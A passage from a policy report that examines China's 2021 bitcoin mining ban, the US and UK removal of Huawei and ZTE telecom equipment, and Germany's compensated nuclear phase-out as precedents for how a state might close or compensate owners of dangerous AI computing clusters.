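Owners could reduce those losses by selling their machines, but so many tried at once that prices dropped. According to Forkast, the price of an S19 fell by a quarter between 15 and 23 June 2021, from $6,176 to $4,632, and buyers were still scarce. Bitmain stopped selling new machines from stock. Owners who could ship their machines abroad kept most of the machines' value but lost the building, the power connection and several months of income.

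Chinese courts made it even harder to recover losses. One court dismissed a company's claim for 5.3 million yuan in mining income lost when its host's power failed. It ruled that the contract was void as contrary to public order because mining wasted energy, and the Supreme People's Court later published the case as a model. In another case, a buyer who asked the court to cancel his purchase of three faulty machines got his 62,000 yuan back. Parties to mining deals could sometimes get their money back, but they could not enforce the contracts.

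China did not compensate the owners of the bitcoin mines it closed. This saved money and avoided encouraging people to build mines in the hope of a buyout, but it also gave every owner a reason to hide their machines or move them, and many did.

### Where the machines went

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) tracks the movement using data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the winnings. The pools reported where their members appeared to be. Estimates of China's share of world mining before the ban range from 46% in April 2021 to nearly 80%, reported by Hong Kong Free Press. The recorded share was zero in July and August 2021.

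World mining also fell steeply, because China had closed the largest part of the industry. The hashrate reached its lowest point, 57.47 EH/s, on 27 June. By 21 December it had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

| Country | Share of world mining, August 2021 | Share, January 2022 | Hashrate, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
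| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% | 71.0 EH/s |
| China | 0% | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% | 24.8 EH/s |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% | 12.2 EH/s |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% | 8.7 EH/s |

The United States gained most, but not all of its growth came from Chinese machines. Its share of global mining had already doubled in the first half of 2021, from 10.6% to 21.8%, partly before the ban took hold. Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang, was a more direct destination for those machines. Its mining peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October, then power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop temporarily. The government also raised taxes on mining and acted against unregistered operators.

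China's recorded hashrate jumped from zero in August to 30.47 EH/s in September, which made the country second in the world again within a month. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have found or built hidden sites on that scale so quickly. They thought many miners had kept operating through the summer, using foreign proxy servers that made their machines appear to be abroad. The researchers thought these miners then became confident enough, as the shock passed, to use Chinese proxies, which are faster.

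The centre's figures support that explanation. They imply that world mining grew by about 16 EH/s between August and September. If China had really added 30 EH/s, mining elsewhere must have fallen by more than 14 EH/s, even though it was still growing in Kazakhstan. Germany and Ireland also had noticeable shares, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. The August figures therefore probably exaggerate how much mining had left China.

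Whether the ban worked depends on which harm it was meant to prevent. It relieved some strain on Chinese power supplies, and emissions from a mine in Texas do not count against China's climate targets. But the ban may have been worse for the climate overall. The Cambridge researchers cite a study which found that it increased bitcoin's carbon footprint, because the machines kept running elsewhere on other fuels. A dangerous AI system is more like the carbon emissions than the power shortage, because a national closure achieves little if a developer can move the system to a neighbouring country and attack or misinform people from there.

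### Mining in China since the ban

In the last quarter of 2025, China had 14.05% of world bitcoin mining, or about 145 EH/s, according to an estimate by the mining company Luxor in TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025). It ranked third, behind the United States and Russia. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* gives an estimate of 15% to 20% from the data firm CryptoQuant. The 145 EH/s is about three-quarters of the world total in December 2021, but power use has grown much less than computing power because newer machines do far more work per unit of electricity.

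Sales figures also suggest that bitcoin mining has revived in China. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue there in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. An unnamed source told Reuters that the share exceeded 50% in the second quarter of 2025, but Canaan did not confirm this.

Miners returned because places such as Xinjiang produce more electricity than they can send to other provinces. They also returned, according to a source at a machine maker, because local governments had overinvested in data centres and were left with idle buildings and power. Some local governments therefore stood to gain from ignoring the ban they were supposed to enforce. Liu Honglin, a lawyer quoted by Reuters, expects officials to relax the policy gradually because nobody can completely stop a profitable business.

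On 6 February 2026 eight central government authorities renewed the ban with a notice that again made each province responsible for closing existing mines and preventing new ones. The notice also prohibited manufacturers from selling mining machines inside China, according to the translation in MEXC's *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026). Canaan had told Reuters three months earlier that such sales were legal, so for more than four years China had banned the use of these machines while letting companies sell them at home. Liao, Xia and colleagues, of the law firm Han Kun, note that under the new notice the parties to a void cryptocurrency deal still bear their own losses.

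Reports of a crackdown can also mislead. In mid-December 2025, a former Canaan executive claimed that mines in Xinjiang were closing one after another, and others said 400,000 machines had been switched off. Burleson (2025) questioned the story in *Bitcoin Mining Network Rebounds After Scare in Xinjiang, China*, and the network's hashrate, or total computing speed, soon recovered. Analysts estimate the hashrate from how often miners find new blocks, which depends partly on luck, so a one-day fall is weak evidence that mines have closed.

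### The reported order to remove foreign AI chips

On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only AI chips made in China. Regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide case by case about projects further along. Free Malaysia Today published the full report as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

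All of this comes from two people whom Reuters did not name. They did not identify the regulators who gave the order, and they did not know whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The NDRC, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), Nvidia and AMD did not answer questions, and Intel declined to comment. One of the sources described a project in a north-western province that had planned to use Nvidia chips and had stopped before construction began. This is the only example in the report, and it involved no installed chips. The order to remove chips may be genuine, but nobody had publicly confirmed that a data centre had done so.

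The order would fit Chinese policy. Officials had already discouraged Chinese technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, citing security concerns, and they want Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers to replace foreign suppliers. Nvidia says its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero. The regulators published no reasons for the order, so it is hard to tell how much it was meant to protect security and how much to create customers for Chinese chips. They objected to where the chips came from, so a data centre could do the same work on Huawei chips.

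State funding gave Beijing its leverage, because a government can attach conditions to a project it helped to pay for more easily than it can order a private owner to scrap equipment. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021, and most Chinese data centres have received some. The sources did not mention compensation or say what owners should do with the chips they removed. Data centres without state money appear to have been outside the order and could have bought those chips.

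The 30% threshold limits the cost. Builders normally install chips late, so a project less than 30% complete would have few to remove and could often cancel an order instead. Sparing nearly finished sites makes sense if the aim is to shift future spending. A government worried about dangerous models would need to target those sites instead, because they are closest to being able to train one.

### What would carry over to an AI cluster

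Like a bitcoin mine, an AI cluster uses so much electricity that the power company is bound to notice it. A state that owns the grid, as China largely does, could therefore close a cluster the way Sichuan closed its mines. Elsewhere, the law and on-site backup power are obstacles, as Colgan and colleagues found in the United States.

Punitive electricity prices would work less well against AI data centers than cutting off their power. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the computing equipment in a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $27 billion. Sichuan's surcharge would add roughly $2.7 billion a year to the campus's electricity bill, about a tenth of the equipment's value. For the miner with an S19, the yearly surcharge was nearly twice the machine's value. An AI company could afford the surcharge for years, or build its own power station.

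AI chips are also as easy to load onto a lorry as mining machines and much more valuable, so their owners have a stronger reason to move them. Export controls make this harder, because the United States restricts where the best AI chips can go, whereas Bitmain and Canaan made mining machines in China and sold them to almost anyone. Barnett and colleagues judged that governments could already track chip shipments. An AI cluster moved abroad would therefore have fewer legal destinations than a bitcoin mine. But scarcity also helps smugglers, who could probably sell a batch of banned AI chips at once, while owners of mining machines struggled to sell them when they flooded the market in June 2021.

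Relocated machines also need a site with enough power. Even if every mining machine in Kazakhstan had been as efficient as an S19, the country's mining at its peak would have drawn more than 900 megawatts. That is close to what Epoch AI expects the single Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle to draw. Miners could spread that load over many small sites with spare power, but moving a whole AI campus would require one place with a gigawatt available, a suitable building and a cooling system, which normally takes years to prepare.

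The biggest technical difference between bitcoin mining and training a large AI model is how the machines work together. Each mining machine guesses on its own and needs only an ordinary internet connection to report its results, so a miner can split a large mine among a hundred sheds and lose almost nothing. Chinese miners survived this way, and the Cambridge researchers describe scattered small sites, often running on off-grid power. Chips training a large AI model have to exchange results constantly over cables much faster than any internet connection, so an owner who scattered them would lose most of the cluster's ability to train the largest models.

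That protection does not extend to models that already exist, since running a model for users takes far fewer chips than training one. An owner could divide a banned cluster into dozens of hidden sites, each running its own copy. Bitcoin's public record lets anyone estimate how much mining is happening worldwide, even when the miners' locations are unknown. AI has no such record, so a regulator could not tell from outside whether the total amount of AI computing had fallen.

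Identifying which AI clusters to close would also be harder. A modern bitcoin machine can do almost nothing except mine, so police in Inner Mongolia could recognize a mine by looking inside the warehouse. An AI chip that trains a dangerous model one week may help a hospital read scans the next, so an owner could plausibly claim that a cluster was doing harmless work, and an inspector would need the operator's records to check. Pledges like Shanghai's might help, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but they depend on the operator's honesty, and some Chinese operators were mining bitcoin themselves.

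## Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks

The United States and the United Kingdom began telling telephone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, years before Chinese regulators reportedly ordered foreign AI chips out of data centres. The US also named ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. Congress promised to reimburse small American carriers, but at first it approved less than half the money they needed. Britain did not reimburse its operators and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove the equipment.

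### The American law

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 became law in March 2020. Its supporters feared that Beijing could use Huawei and ZTE equipment for espionage, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Both companies deny this (Neenan 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*).

The Act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, to publish a list of equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security. It also required the FCC to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the Huawei and ZTE equipment in their networks, a program the industry calls "rip and replace".

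At first, only carriers with two million or fewer customers qualified. Congress raised the limit to ten million in December 2020, when it approved the first funding. The recipients included at least one school district in Texas but none of the largest carriers.

Two rules reduced the moral hazard of paying for removal. The scheme covered only equipment that a carrier had obtained by 30 June 2020. Applicants also had to promise never to buy or rent listed equipment again, even with their own money.

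### From application to close-out

A carrier goes through six steps.

1. **Application.** The carrier lists its Huawei and ZTE equipment and estimates what it will cost to remove, replace and destroy it. It can use prices from an FCC catalogue or supply its own estimates with supporting documents. The FCC also published a list of suggested replacements.
2. **Allocation.** The FCC approves the estimate and sets aside a sum for the carrier.
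3. **Claims.** The carrier submits invoices. The accounting firm Ernst & Young, which administers the fund, checks them with FCC staff. Among other things they compare the new equipment's functions with the old, which makes it harder to charge the government for an upgrade.
4. **Removal, replacement and disposal.** The carrier has one year from its first payment to finish. It cannot claim for work it does after the deadline.
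5. **Certification.** Within ten days of the deadline, the carrier must certify that it has removed, replaced and disposed of everything. If it is still working, it can say so and has another 60 days to file an updated certificate.
6. **Close-out.** The carrier has 120 days from the deadline to submit its last claims, then 60 more to account for its spending. Ernst & Young visits every recipient at some point, usually at this stage, to confirm that the carrier spent the money properly and destroyed the equipment.

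The FCC describes these last stages in *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026). Carriers must also report progress every 90 days and keep their records for ten years after the final payment. A carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation must repay all the funding it received.

### Proving that the equipment is gone

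The FCC requires carriers to make the equipment permanently inoperable, so they cannot sell it in working order to another network, including one abroad. Many Chinese bitcoin miners, by contrast, shipped their machines to other countries.

In its *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021), the FCC sorted equipment by how it handles data. The servers that identify subscribers store customer data, so the FCC recommended that carriers wipe, destroy and recycle them. Antennas and radio units process data without storing it, so carriers could skip wiping them. Cables and brackets could go straight to recycling once permanently dismantled. The FCC also suggested detailed inventories, tracking during transport and certificates from the company that destroyed the equipment. These methods were voluntary, but a carrier that used others risked having the FCC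 reject them later.

Even with these records, some carriers lost equipment. Texas 10, a small broadband company, certified that it had disposed of all the equipment although it could not find some of it. The company had not claimed money for the missing items and cooperated once the FCC asked, and it paid $10,000 under the FCC's *Texas 10, LLC* (2026) settlement. Another carrier paid $11,000 after it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC also proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications Services for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises.

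These sums are tiny compared with the cost of replacing a network, so the main deterrent must be the threat of having to repay the whole reimbursement. The cases also show the importance of a complete first inventory, because auditors can only look for equipment that was recorded. A government that ordered AI chips scrapped would face the same difficulty with smaller and more valuable objects.

### What a 40% payment did

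Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020, before carriers had submitted their costs. The FCC later approved cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion, and in 2022 it allocated each successful applicant 39.5% of its approved amount.

A carrier in that position had no good option. It could borrow the other $6 million, which a small rural company might never recover from its customers. It could replace part of the network and run equipment from two suppliers side by side, or it could wait for Congress to provide more money. It could not switch off the Huawei equipment without replacing it, because its customers would lose their service.

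Many carriers started some of the work and then asked for more time, which the FCC repeatedly granted because of the funding shortfall. In its first report to Congress, in January 2023, the agency named lack of money as the main obstacle. Much of the equipment judged an unacceptable risk under the law therefore stayed in place.

In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, enough to cover the program's funding shortfall. The FCC borrowed all of it in March 2025 and raised the allocations of the remaining small carriers to 100%. The first payments from the new money went out on 8 May 2025, which gave those carriers until 8 May 2026 to finish.

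The FCC initially refused applications from Level 3 Communications, a larger applicant, for lack of money. In 2025 it allocated the company the remaining funds, which covered 29.79% of its approved costs. Level 3 has until May 2027 to finish. Judging by the first round, it will probably struggle to do so on that budget, although a larger company may be able to cover the rest itself.

The FCC repaid the Treasury loan in full with money from a June 2026 auction of radio spectrum, which raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. Taxpayers still bore the cost indirectly, because the government could have spent the auction money on something else.

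### How many carriers have finished

By mid-June 2026, carriers had certified that the work was complete for 53 of the 126 small-carrier projects (42%), and 12 projects had finished close-out, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The agency sent the report to Congress five weeks after the deadline.

*Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) compared the 53 with 13 in the previous December. But Broadband Breakfast had earlier described those 13 as participants that had begun closing out, a later step than certifying, so the real increase was probably smaller. Full funding still likely helped, since carriers could finally order everything they needed, but the approaching deadline would also have pushed them to finish.

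The spending figures reflect the same long delay. By the end of May 2026, about four years after it accepted the applications, the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had appropriated in 2020. Some carriers had done work they had not yet claimed for, but most of the damage from underfunding still seems to have come from carriers putting off projects they could not be sure of finishing.

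The FCC became stricter with carriers once the money had arrived. In March 2026 it warned them that extensions would be difficult to obtain, and at the end of that month it refused two. One was for the school district, which blamed a global shortage of memory chips but did not explain how the shortage had delayed its project. On 1 May the agency gave 26 companies up to six more months and said it expected no further extensions to be necessary. It granted four more in June and four in September, one of them running to March 2027. In October it approved 14 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*). Some companies may appear in more than one batch, so adding these figures could count them twice.

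Carriers had some reason to treat the deadlines as negotiable. The FCC had extended them for years when Congress was at fault, and it could hardly cut off a rural network in 2026 for being a few months late. Refusing an extension would also have ended reimbursement for the carrier's remaining work, making the carrier less likely to finish.

### The British direction

In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G, the newest generation of mobile network. In July it reversed that decision and announced that operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove all of it by the end of 2027. BT, Vodafone and Three had all launched 5G with Huawei equipment in parts of their networks.

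The July decision had no specific legal force until Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021. The Act lets a minister restrict the use of a named supplier's equipment if necessary in the interests of national security. In October 2022 the government used this power to send 35 operators a binding direction (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). The direction contains 12 requirements with separate deadlines.

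The most urgent requirement was to remove Huawei from the network core, the central systems that control a network and route its traffic. After consulting the operators, the government extended this deadline by 11 months, to the end of December 2023. It also delayed a limit on Huawei equipment in fibre broadband from July to October 2023, according to Comms Business' *Huawei kit removal legal documents handed to operators*.

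Britain created no equivalent of the American fund. In 2020 The Verge's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks, with total removal by 2027* put the expected cost at £2 billion. The government expected the decision to delay the spread of 5G by up to two years, so customers would also bear part of the burden by waiting longer for better service.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Huawei and ZTE, in the networks of qualifying carriers | Huawei, mainly in 5G networks |
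| Who pays | The federal government | Operators |
| Cost | $4.98 billion in approved estimates | About £2 billion, expected in 2020 |
| Deadline | One year from first payment; 8 May 2026 for most, with later extensions | Core by end of 2023; all 5G by end of 2027 |
| Progress | 53 of 126 projects certified by June 2026 | Ofcom reports to ministers |

The American and British costs are not directly comparable because the American programme replaces whole networks in thinly populated areas, while the British one mostly covers recent equipment owned by companies with millions of customers. The British figure was also an early forecast, whereas the American one was based on detailed applications.

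The British timetable suited the operators better. BT and Vodafone had warned that removal would take at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*, and the government gave them seven. An operator with that much notice can replace equipment as it wears out and spread the cost over several budgets. The American law allowed one year from first payment, but some carriers will still be removing equipment in 2027, seven years after the Act.

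Britain's progress is much harder to find out. In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, whether the four big mobile companies had met each stage of the direction. Ofcom replied that it did not hold the answer (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It collects progress information from operators and reports to the minister, who decides whether they have complied. Ofcom suggested asking the minister's department and warned that national security exceptions might apply to future requests.

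The American programme publishes carriers' progress reports because Congress wanted to know how the money was spent. Compensation earned the FCC the carriers' goodwill and also helped it monitor them, because they must list their equipment and admit inspectors to have their invoices paid. A government that pays nothing can demand the same information by law, as Britain does, but it has less need to show the public the results.

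### Did anyone show the hazard publicly?

Both governments based their arguments mainly on what could happen. The United States argued that China could pressure Chinese companies. Its case did not depend on finding a backdoor in a particular machine, and the Act's test of "unacceptable risk" did not require proof that anyone had used one. Huawei challenged the FCC's earlier restrictions in a federal appeals court and has repeatedly denied that it poses a security risk.

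Britain made a more technical argument. Its National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed new American sanctions on Huawei and concluded that they would compromise the security of the company's 5G equipment. That conclusion is easiest to defend for future products, because a manufacturer that loses its usual suppliers has to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar parts. It is less convincing for radio units already on masts in January 2020, when the government accepted Huawei in a limited role, though those units would still need spare parts and software updates for years.

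Sceptics could also argue that politics influenced Britain's decision. IET's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September* noted that Britain's intelligence allies were pressing it to exclude the company at the time. One of those allies had also imposed the sanctions that created the technical problem.

There are good reasons for acting without public proof. Intelligence agencies may be unable to publish evidence without exposing its source. A deliberate weakness in software can look exactly like a programmer's mistake, and a government that waits for someone to exploit it may find out during a war. Huawei also had more chance to respond than Anthropic, which had 90 minutes in the case of Fable 5. The British government consulted Huawei and the operators before it issued the notices, and it published its reasons for considering the company high-risk.

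The drawback of a finding based on the supplier's nationality is that it has no natural limit. The FCC has since added routers, drones and certain robots from every foreign country to its list, including allied countries to which the argument about Chinese intelligence law does not apply. It then granted temporary exemptions to router suppliers because companies could not manage without them.

In September 2026 the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FCC introduced a bill to restrict the process, which they said lacked "transparency, consistency, and clarity". The FCC would have to notify Congress before adding anything to the list, and Congress could cancel an addition. The list could include only equipment from companies that a foreign adversary controls. The bill would not require officials to publish their evidence.

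### What had to exist before removal

A telephone company has to get new equipment working before it can remove the old, so removal depends on other manufacturers having enough to sell. Vodafone told customers in 2020 that it would gradually replace its Huawei equipment with other suppliers' products and that service would continue during the work.

In the status updates before the June 2026 report, about 35% of American funding recipients still reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. They complained of price rises, long waits and increased competition for the same products. Paying all the small carriers on the same day and giving them the same deadline probably made this worse, because they all had to order at once. Part of the increase may come from a change in which carriers were reporting. Carriers stop sending updates once they certify completion,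 so the later figure leaves out many that had finished.

Half of the 26 companies that received extensions in May cited supply problems, including shortages of steel, antennas, software and disposal services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). Others were waiting for permission to work on federal or tribal land. One company had to move a migratory bird's nest from a pole, and another, in Alaska, had to carry materials by barge and then helicopter. Anyone planning a compulsory replacement programme should expect delays like these, few of which had anything to do with Huawei.

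Late reimbursement could also delay shipments. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, reported that Eltopia Communications, a rural carrier, said slow reimbursement was preventing a shipment from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. Small carriers without much cash cannot easily buy a new network and wait to be reimbursed.

Texas 10 removed all the Huawei and ZTE equipment it could find and replaced none of it. It now has no operating income and expects to close by the end of 2026. For its remaining customers, the result was the same as an order to shut down the network. The settlement does not give the company's reasons, so Texas 10 may already have been in decline and used the programme to clear its sites.

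A state would also need replacement chips for an AI cluster if it objected to the existing ones but wanted the computing to continue, as China apparently did. China could rely on domestic manufacturers, including Huawei itself. If a state objected to the computing, it could order the cluster to stop at once without replacing its chips. Customers who depended on the cluster would need another provider, and a sensible order would give them time to find one unless the danger was immediate.

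## Germany's closure of nuclear and coal plants

The American and British governments decided themselves how much telephone companies would get for removing Huawei equipment. In Germany, the owners of nuclear power stations went to court over the closures of 2011, and the judges had to decide which losses the state must compensate when it closes something it considers too risky. The owners settled in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. For coal plants, Germany wrote compensation into the law from the start and made most owners compete for it.

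### Extension, accident and exit

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power in 2002. After a deal with the energy companies, parliament fixed how much electricity each plant could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years. Owners could transfer unused allowance to newer plants. A plant had to close when its allowance ran out, but the law set no final date. Compliance was easy to check because each plant's output was metered, and the radiation protection office published each plant's production, transfers and remaining allowance.

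A new government thought nuclear power should last longer, as a "bridging technology" until other sources could replace it. In late 2010 parliament gave the plants extra allowances, enough for an average of about 12 more years each. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. The German environment ministry announced a moratorium five days later, and by August parliament had cancelled the extra allowances and given every plant a closing date.

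Germany's 17 nuclear units had supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Eight of them, listed in World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, closed immediately, and the other nine had to close in stages by the end of 2022.

### Why the exit was lawful

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, three of the four companies that owned the plants, challenged the 2011 law. They argued that parliament had contradicted itself by accepting the risk of nuclear power in 2010 and rejecting it a few months later, without new evidence about the safety of German reactors.

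The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) agreed that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in Germany, but upheld most of the law. Nuclear accidents are extremely unlikely but potentially enormous, so how much of that risk to accept is a political question, and parliament may respond when an accident elsewhere changes how much risk the public will accept. The risk was real and long known, and closing the plants 12 years earlier reduced it considerably.

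The judges ruled that parliament needs weighty reasons to interfere seriously with property, and that these must rest on realistic dangers behind the public's fears. They also found that a wish to follow public opinion will often not justify a sudden policy change that affects legally protected investments. A government that closed AI clusters after an accident abroad could argue that such a danger existed, but it would have to show that the same kind of accident could happen at home.

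It also did not matter that Germany would still be exposed to reactors just across its borders. A law has to be capable of serving its purpose, and this one reduced the risk from plants in Germany. This test is generous and would probably allow a state to close a dangerous AI cluster even if a competitor was building one in a neighboring country.

The owners also argued, unsuccessfully, that parliament had singled them out. The German constitution generally forbids laws that restrict basic rights in a single case, but the 2011 law applied to every remaining plant. A law against one named AI model would be more vulnerable to this challenge, unless the state could show that the model was the only one of its kind.

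### Why it was not an expropriation

Under the German constitution, the state must compensate an owner whose property it expropriates. The judges held that expropriation occurs only when the state takes property from its owner and acquires it, for itself or for someone else, to serve a public purpose. Germany stopped the owners from using their reactors but did not acquire the reactors or the right to run them. Such a restriction does not count as expropriation, even if the property loses nearly all its value.

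The court's main reason was that, in practice, the state usually does not want to own an object it regards as a burden on the public. The court's examples include the proceeds of crime and restricted breeds of dangerous dog. If every measure against such objects required compensation, the state would have to pay people to stop doing things it had good reason to forbid.

On this reasoning, an order to delete an AI model would not be an expropriation in Germany, but an order to hand a company's computing cluster to the army would be, because the state would gain the use of the machines.

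But an owner who has not been expropriated may still have a claim to compensation. If a restriction takes away a specific part of someone's property, parliament has to consider whether the restriction is proportionate only if the owner is compensated. Judges then look at how far the owner is responsible for the problem, what the law had led the owner to expect, and whether competitors bear the same burden.

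### Which losses the state had to make good

The largest loss was the extra allowance from 2010, more than 1,800 terawatt-hours of electricity. The state owed no compensation for it because Parliament had granted it for reasons of energy policy, the companies had done nothing in return, and it had lasted only a few months before the government turned against it.

The 2002 allowances deserved much stronger protection because they compensated the companies for losing the right to run their plants indefinitely, and because the government had presented them as a reliable basis for planning. Under the 2011 closing dates, E.ON and EnBW, the fourth company, had enough reactor time to use up their allowances, but RWE and Vattenfall did not.

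Vattenfall could not use about 46 terawatt-hours of its generation allowance, roughly two-thirds of what remained at the end of 2010, mainly because its Krümmel plant closed early, after only 27 years. The government gave the court no good reason for treating Krümmel differently. RWE did not have enough reactors left to use the transferable allowance it had received for dropping a claim against the state over Mülheim-Kärlich, a plant that had already shut before the 2002 law.

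Both companies could in theory have sold their surplus. But E.ON and EnBW were the only potential buyers and did not need much, so they could largely set the price. The judges therefore did not consider a sale a reasonable option.

The third loss was money spent on the plants because of the extension. RWE, for example, said it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 without further refitting if parliament had not extended its life. The state had to provide a settlement for investments made between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the ministry announced the moratorium. Anyone who invested earlier, relying on a coalition agreement or a draft bill, did so at their own risk.

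This third rule may matter most for AI. A government that approves a model and soon afterwards bans it would not owe the developer the profits it had hoped for, but might owe it the cost of work it did because of the approval.

Parliament could correct the faults by letting some plants run longer, ensuring that owners could sell their allowances on fair terms, or paying compensation. The compensation had to be appropriate but could be less than full value. The closing dates stayed in force in the meantime, so the owners' partial victory did not allow them to keep the reactors running.

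### A failed law, then a settlement

The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018. Parliament passed a compensation law that July, and World Nuclear News says payments under it could reach €1 billion. The law would take effect only when the European Commission approved it under EU state aid rules or issued a binding statement that approval was unnecessary. Officials in the Commission's competition department wrote informally that they did not think Germany needed approval, and the German government announced that the law was in force.

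In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found that the 2018 amendment had never taken effect, because the European Commission's informal letter was not the binding statement the amendment required (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). The amendment would have been inadequate anyway. It required owners to try to sell their allowances on "adequate" terms before claiming money, without telling them what terms would count, so an owner had to accept a poor offer or risk getting nothing.

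The government then negotiated. On 5 March 2021 it announced a deal with all four companies, and the parties signed the contract on 25 March. The federal environment ministry, in Bundesumweltministerium's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, gave the amounts:

| Company | Unusable electricity allowances | Devalued investments | Total from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | none | €1,425 million |
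| RWE | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | none | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | none | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |
| All four | €2,285 million | €142.5 million | €2,427.5 million |

The state compensated RWE for 25.9 terawatt-hours and Vattenfall for 35.3, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. Vattenfall also sold another 13 terawatt-hours to E.ON, which refused to pay more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour, so the state paid the remaining €19.30. Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* (2021) gives the company's total as €1,606 million because it includes this sale.

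The state paid just over €2 billion for the allowances that nobody could use, more than twice the roughly €850 million it would have paid at E.ON's price. The best justification is that E.ON offered a low price because it knew Vattenfall had almost nobody else to sell to. According to the contract, reproduced in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), the parties derived the €33.22 price from current market conditions.

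Vattenfall called the deal a conservative implementation of the rulings, and the environment minister, Svenja Schulze, said the companies had originally demanded far more, according to Clean Energy Wire. In return for the compensation, the companies dropped all their cases and gave up the right to bring new ones over the nuclear exit.

### Vattenfall's second case

Unlike RWE, Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, so it could also sue Germany as a foreign investor under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement that protects investments in energy. Arbitrators appointed for the case, rather than national judges, hear such claims. Vattenfall brought its claim in 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, while its complaint was also before the German court. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v Germany II*, an entry in the UN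 trade body's database of such disputes, puts the amount claimed at €4.7 billion.

Germany tried to stop the case by arguing that EU law did not allow a company from one member state to take another member state to arbitration, but the tribunal rejected this in August 2018. Germany then tried twice, without success, to have all three arbitrators disqualified. The tribunal recorded the end of the case on 9 November 2021 without deciding whether Germany had broken the treaty.

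The case's influence on the settlement is disputed. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argues that Germany paid far too much, because investors usually inflate their claims and Vattenfall could hardly have expected more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. But RWE, a German company that could not have brought such a claim against Germany, got the same price per megawatt-hour. So the arbitration does not seem to have gotten Vattenfall a better rate than RWE, though it may have made the government more willing to settle with all the companies.

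RWE and its Dutch subsidiary made a similar claim, seeking €1.4 billion after the Netherlands banned coal-fired power. They and the Dutch government ended the case in January 2024, after Germany's highest civil court ruled the claim impermissible under EU law, according to Law360's *Investors’ $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024). It is therefore much harder for EU investors to take EU governments to arbitration than it was when Vattenfall sued.

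That obstacle does not apply to Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, a Swiss utility, because Switzerland is outside the EU. The company sued Germany over the coal exit in 2023. It owns 15.84% of a coal plant at Lünen, according to UNCTAD's *Germany*. UNCTAD still listed the case as pending at the end of August 2026.

The Energy Charter Treaty covers energy, so it would probably not protect an AI data centre. Many other investment treaties cover foreign-owned businesses generally, and data centres often have foreign shareholders or lenders. A government planning to close a data centre should find out who the owners are and which treaties protect them before it decides how much to pay them, because an arbitration tribunal can award compensation even when the national courts have upheld the closure.

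### Auctions for hard coal

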